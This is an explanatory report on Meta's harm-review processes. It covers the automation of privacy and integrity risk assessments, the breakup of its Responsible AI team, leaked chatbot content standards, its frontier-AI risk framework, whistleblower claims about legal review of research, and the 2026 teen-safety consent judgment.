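Meta continued to review its products for harm after it closed the Responsible Innovation team. Other employees already checked new features before launch and, unlike Stewart's advisers, could hold a product back. Meta has since automated much of that checking and reorganized its AI review, and a 2026 court settlement gave an outside auditor a role. No public evidence shows that the team's closure caused any of these changes.

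### Automated launch reviews

For years, employees examined updates to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in what the company called privacy and integrity reviews. They asked whether a feature might violate users' privacy, harm minors or help misleading and toxic content spread. A product team could not release an update to billions of people until these reviewers approved it, according to Allyn and Bond's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025). Current and former employees said that a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required the privacy reviews.

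In the spring of 2025 Meta began automating most of these decisions. Internal documents that NPR obtained describe a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies risks and sets requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team verifies that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to request it.

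The AI system can still impose conditions on a launch, but it relies on what a product team reports about its own project, and a team can't report a harm it hasn't thought of. The Responsible Innovation team held Foresight Workshops to find such harms.

Meta said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. It also said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy program, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. The documents, however, showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Both accounts could be true if Meta automated only routine cases in those areas. The new procedure leaves much of the judgment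 about which cases are routine to the product team.

Krieger, who had left Meta three years earlier, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that the company does not mainly evaluate them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks", but he thought automation could streamline the reviews if Meta didn't push it too far. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favorable. She said automated systems could cut duplicated effort, but that people still needed to check them. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, rejected the idea outright, arguing in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact.

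No known comparison shows how many harms each system missed, which would be the best evidence. European users may see less change, because Meta's Irish headquarters was to keep control of decisions about products and data in the European Union.

In October 2025 Meta cut the staff who did this work. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025) put the number at more than 100. That article and Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025) both described a memo from Michel Protti, the executive in charge of privacy and compliance for Meta's products. Protti wrote that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", so the company no longer needed as many people in some areas (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). As part of the cuts, Meta also appeared to merge several privacy and regulatory groups into one.

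The memo shows that Meta used automation to employ fewer reviewers. Automation may also have freed reviewers to spend somewhat more time on difficult cases, which is one argument for using it.

### Who reviews Meta's AI?

The Responsible AI team, which Facebook formed in 2019 according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*, outlasted the Responsible Innovation team by about a year. In November 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had broken up the Responsible AI team. Most of its members joined the generative AI group, which built products such as chatbots, and some went to AI infrastructure. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) described the breakup as part of a plan to put more resources into generative AI.

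Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said the company would keep investing in safe AI development and that former members of the Responsible AI team would continue to support it across Meta, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. This resembles Meta's 2022 promise to expand responsible innovation work within product teams. No public record shows that the Responsible AI team could stop a launch before or after it was split up.

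More is public about how Meta set limits for its chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined what behavior staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's generative AI (carried in Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, 2025). The rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also let a chatbot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and write false stories as long as it added a disclaimer.

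According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta therefore can't attribute the rules to a lack of review or ethical expertise. It is not public whether anyone objected to particular passages, or whether the chief ethicist alone could have blocked them.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that the examples involving children were mistaken and contradicted company policy, and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them, but Stone said it had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. In his *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, Senator Markey criticized the company for acting only when the rules became public.

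Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, distinguished between a company letting users post troubling content and producing it itself. Much of Meta's experience was with other people's posts, but in this case its reviewers were deciding what the company's own software could tell a child.

Meta has a more formal process for its most capable models. It announced the current version in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, and its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out the steps. Staff first compare a planned model with similar ones and hold workshops, sometimes with outside experts, to imagine how it could contribute to a catastrophe. They then test it, usually without its safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign it a risk level.

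A model that could contribute substantially to one of the catastrophes is rated at least "high", and Meta may release it only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". If a model is rated "critical", Meta may continue developing it only if the risk can be kept acceptable. After a second assessment with the safeguards in place, the executives can approve the release, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards. In July 2026, for example, Meta released a model that had reached the "high" level in testing, after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

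This gives the two executives clear authority to stop a launch. But the director works under the Chief AI Officer, who heads the company's AI work and makes the final decision. Meta has promised to publish a report on each major release, which would at least let outsiders examine the reasoning.

The framework covers only catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. To qualify, a harm must be plausible, devastating in scale, currently impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Most harms on the Responsible Innovation team's list of ten Dimensions would fail at least one of these tests. For example, a chatbot that flirts with teenagers could hurt many of them without meeting Meta's definition of a catastrophe.

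Meta leaves gradual and partly reversible harms to "other safety and integrity processes". The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, for instance, discusses the model's content safety and general behavior but treats both as outside the framework. Meta also requires a risk review for every new launch. If this is the review it began automating in 2025, software may now make many of the initial decisions about the social effects of Meta's AI.

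### Did lawyers edit research on harm?

Reviewers also need evidence, and Zuckerberg had cited a lack of it when he rejected the ban on cosmetic procedure filters in 2020. Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta for more than six years and studied its virtual reality products, says company lawyers limited the evidence researchers could collect. He was one of six current and former employees whose sworn declarations, supported by thousands of pages of documents, reached Congress in 2025.

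*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* contains Sattizahn's answers to follow-up questions from members of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He wrote that lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects, including harm to children, at every stage. They told him that some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results. They also restricted how he could analyze data, told him how to present his findings and limited who inside the company could see them. He wrote that lawyers edited the results in almost every report he published after Frances Haugen, another whistleblower, made her disclosures in 2021. When researchers objected, lawyers warned them of "negative outcomes".

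Meta disputed that lawyers could approve or reject research projects and said they never edited results. Dani Lever, a spokesperson, called the whistleblowers' account a "predetermined and false narrative". Stone said the company had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replied that he and his colleagues had carried out many of those studies under the restrictions they had described.

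The number of studies does little to answer a complaint about how lawyers shaped them. The two sides directly contradict each other about editing, and comparing drafts from before and after legal review would be the best way to find out who is right. Sworn statements from six people carry some weight, though Sattizahn's written answers give one side of a dispute.

The two sides also disagree about why Meta deleted data on child grooming and sexual harm. Lever said privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. Sattizahn said the law did not apply, because the researchers had not interviewed the child or gathered identifying information, and that the child's mother had consented in any case.

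If his account is accurate, the lawyers could prevent a study that might have given someone else a reason to block a product launch. He did not claim that the lawyers blocked launches themselves.

### The consent judgment of August 2026

On August 26, 2026, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, entered a consent judgment between Meta and the states that had accused it of harming young users. A consent judgment is a settlement that a court can enforce as its own order. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey had gone to trial against the company eight days earlier. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

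Counts of the parties vary because more governments joined the settlement than the original lawsuit. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture* explains that 33 states brought the federal case in 2023, while 51 attorneys general, including some from US territories, signed the broader agreement. Texas reached a separate settlement, which brings the total to 52. Massachusetts, whose own lawsuit made the emails about cosmetic procedure filters public, was among the 51.

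Sources give different totals for Meta's settlement payments. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) gives a maximum of $17 billion over ten years. *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (PPC Land, 2026) gives $17.2 billion, based on the settlement's exhibits. Meta's own figure of $18 billion apparently includes Texas, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (AEI, 2026) also reaches about $18 billion by combining the multistate and Texas agreements.

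Meta may never owe the full $18 billion. Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (2026) reports that about $12.7 billion is guaranteed. The other $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and paying the same amount between them. According to Bansal and Hendrix, Snap must also adopt the limits for this condition to be met. Even the full $17 billion would average $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

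The judgment bans cosmetic procedure filters for users under 18. The ban Stewart proposed in 2019 would have covered adults too. Meta must also hide like counts from minors, limit their time on its apps to two hours a day by default, and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift the time limit or the overnight block.

These protections depend on Meta knowing who is a minor, and Sattizahn had told senators that Meta lacked reliable data on age. The judgment gives the company a year to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults to a set standard of accuracy. Sattizahn also wrote that few people used the parental supervision tools in virtual reality. The new time limits partly avoid that problem because they apply even if a parent does nothing. Gonzalez Rogers still worried about ways around the controls and about teenagers whose parents could not or would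 not monitor them, according to the Daily Journal, but she declined to prolong the case "for a tweak".

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor, who can question staff, examine systems, internal documents and raw data, and report concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

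This is much more access than outsiders have had to Meta's earlier harm reviews, but it excludes legally privileged material, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The exclusion could matter if lawyers are as involved in research as Sattizahn says, because Meta might claim privilege over their advice. The public will get summaries of the findings, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that states would apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. Parents then could not judge the data themselves.

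The auditor assesses how Meta carries out the settlement, but the published terms don't mention any power to stop a launch. Only the courts can enforce or change the judgment. Most of its obligations last ten years. They don't address every feature that critics consider harmful. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, noted that they don't cover infinite scroll, which keeps supplying new posts. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, wanted Meta to be required to show that harm had fallen, using independent measurements of what young people experience. Meta has until about the end of February 2027 to make the main product changes, so it is too early to know whether they work.
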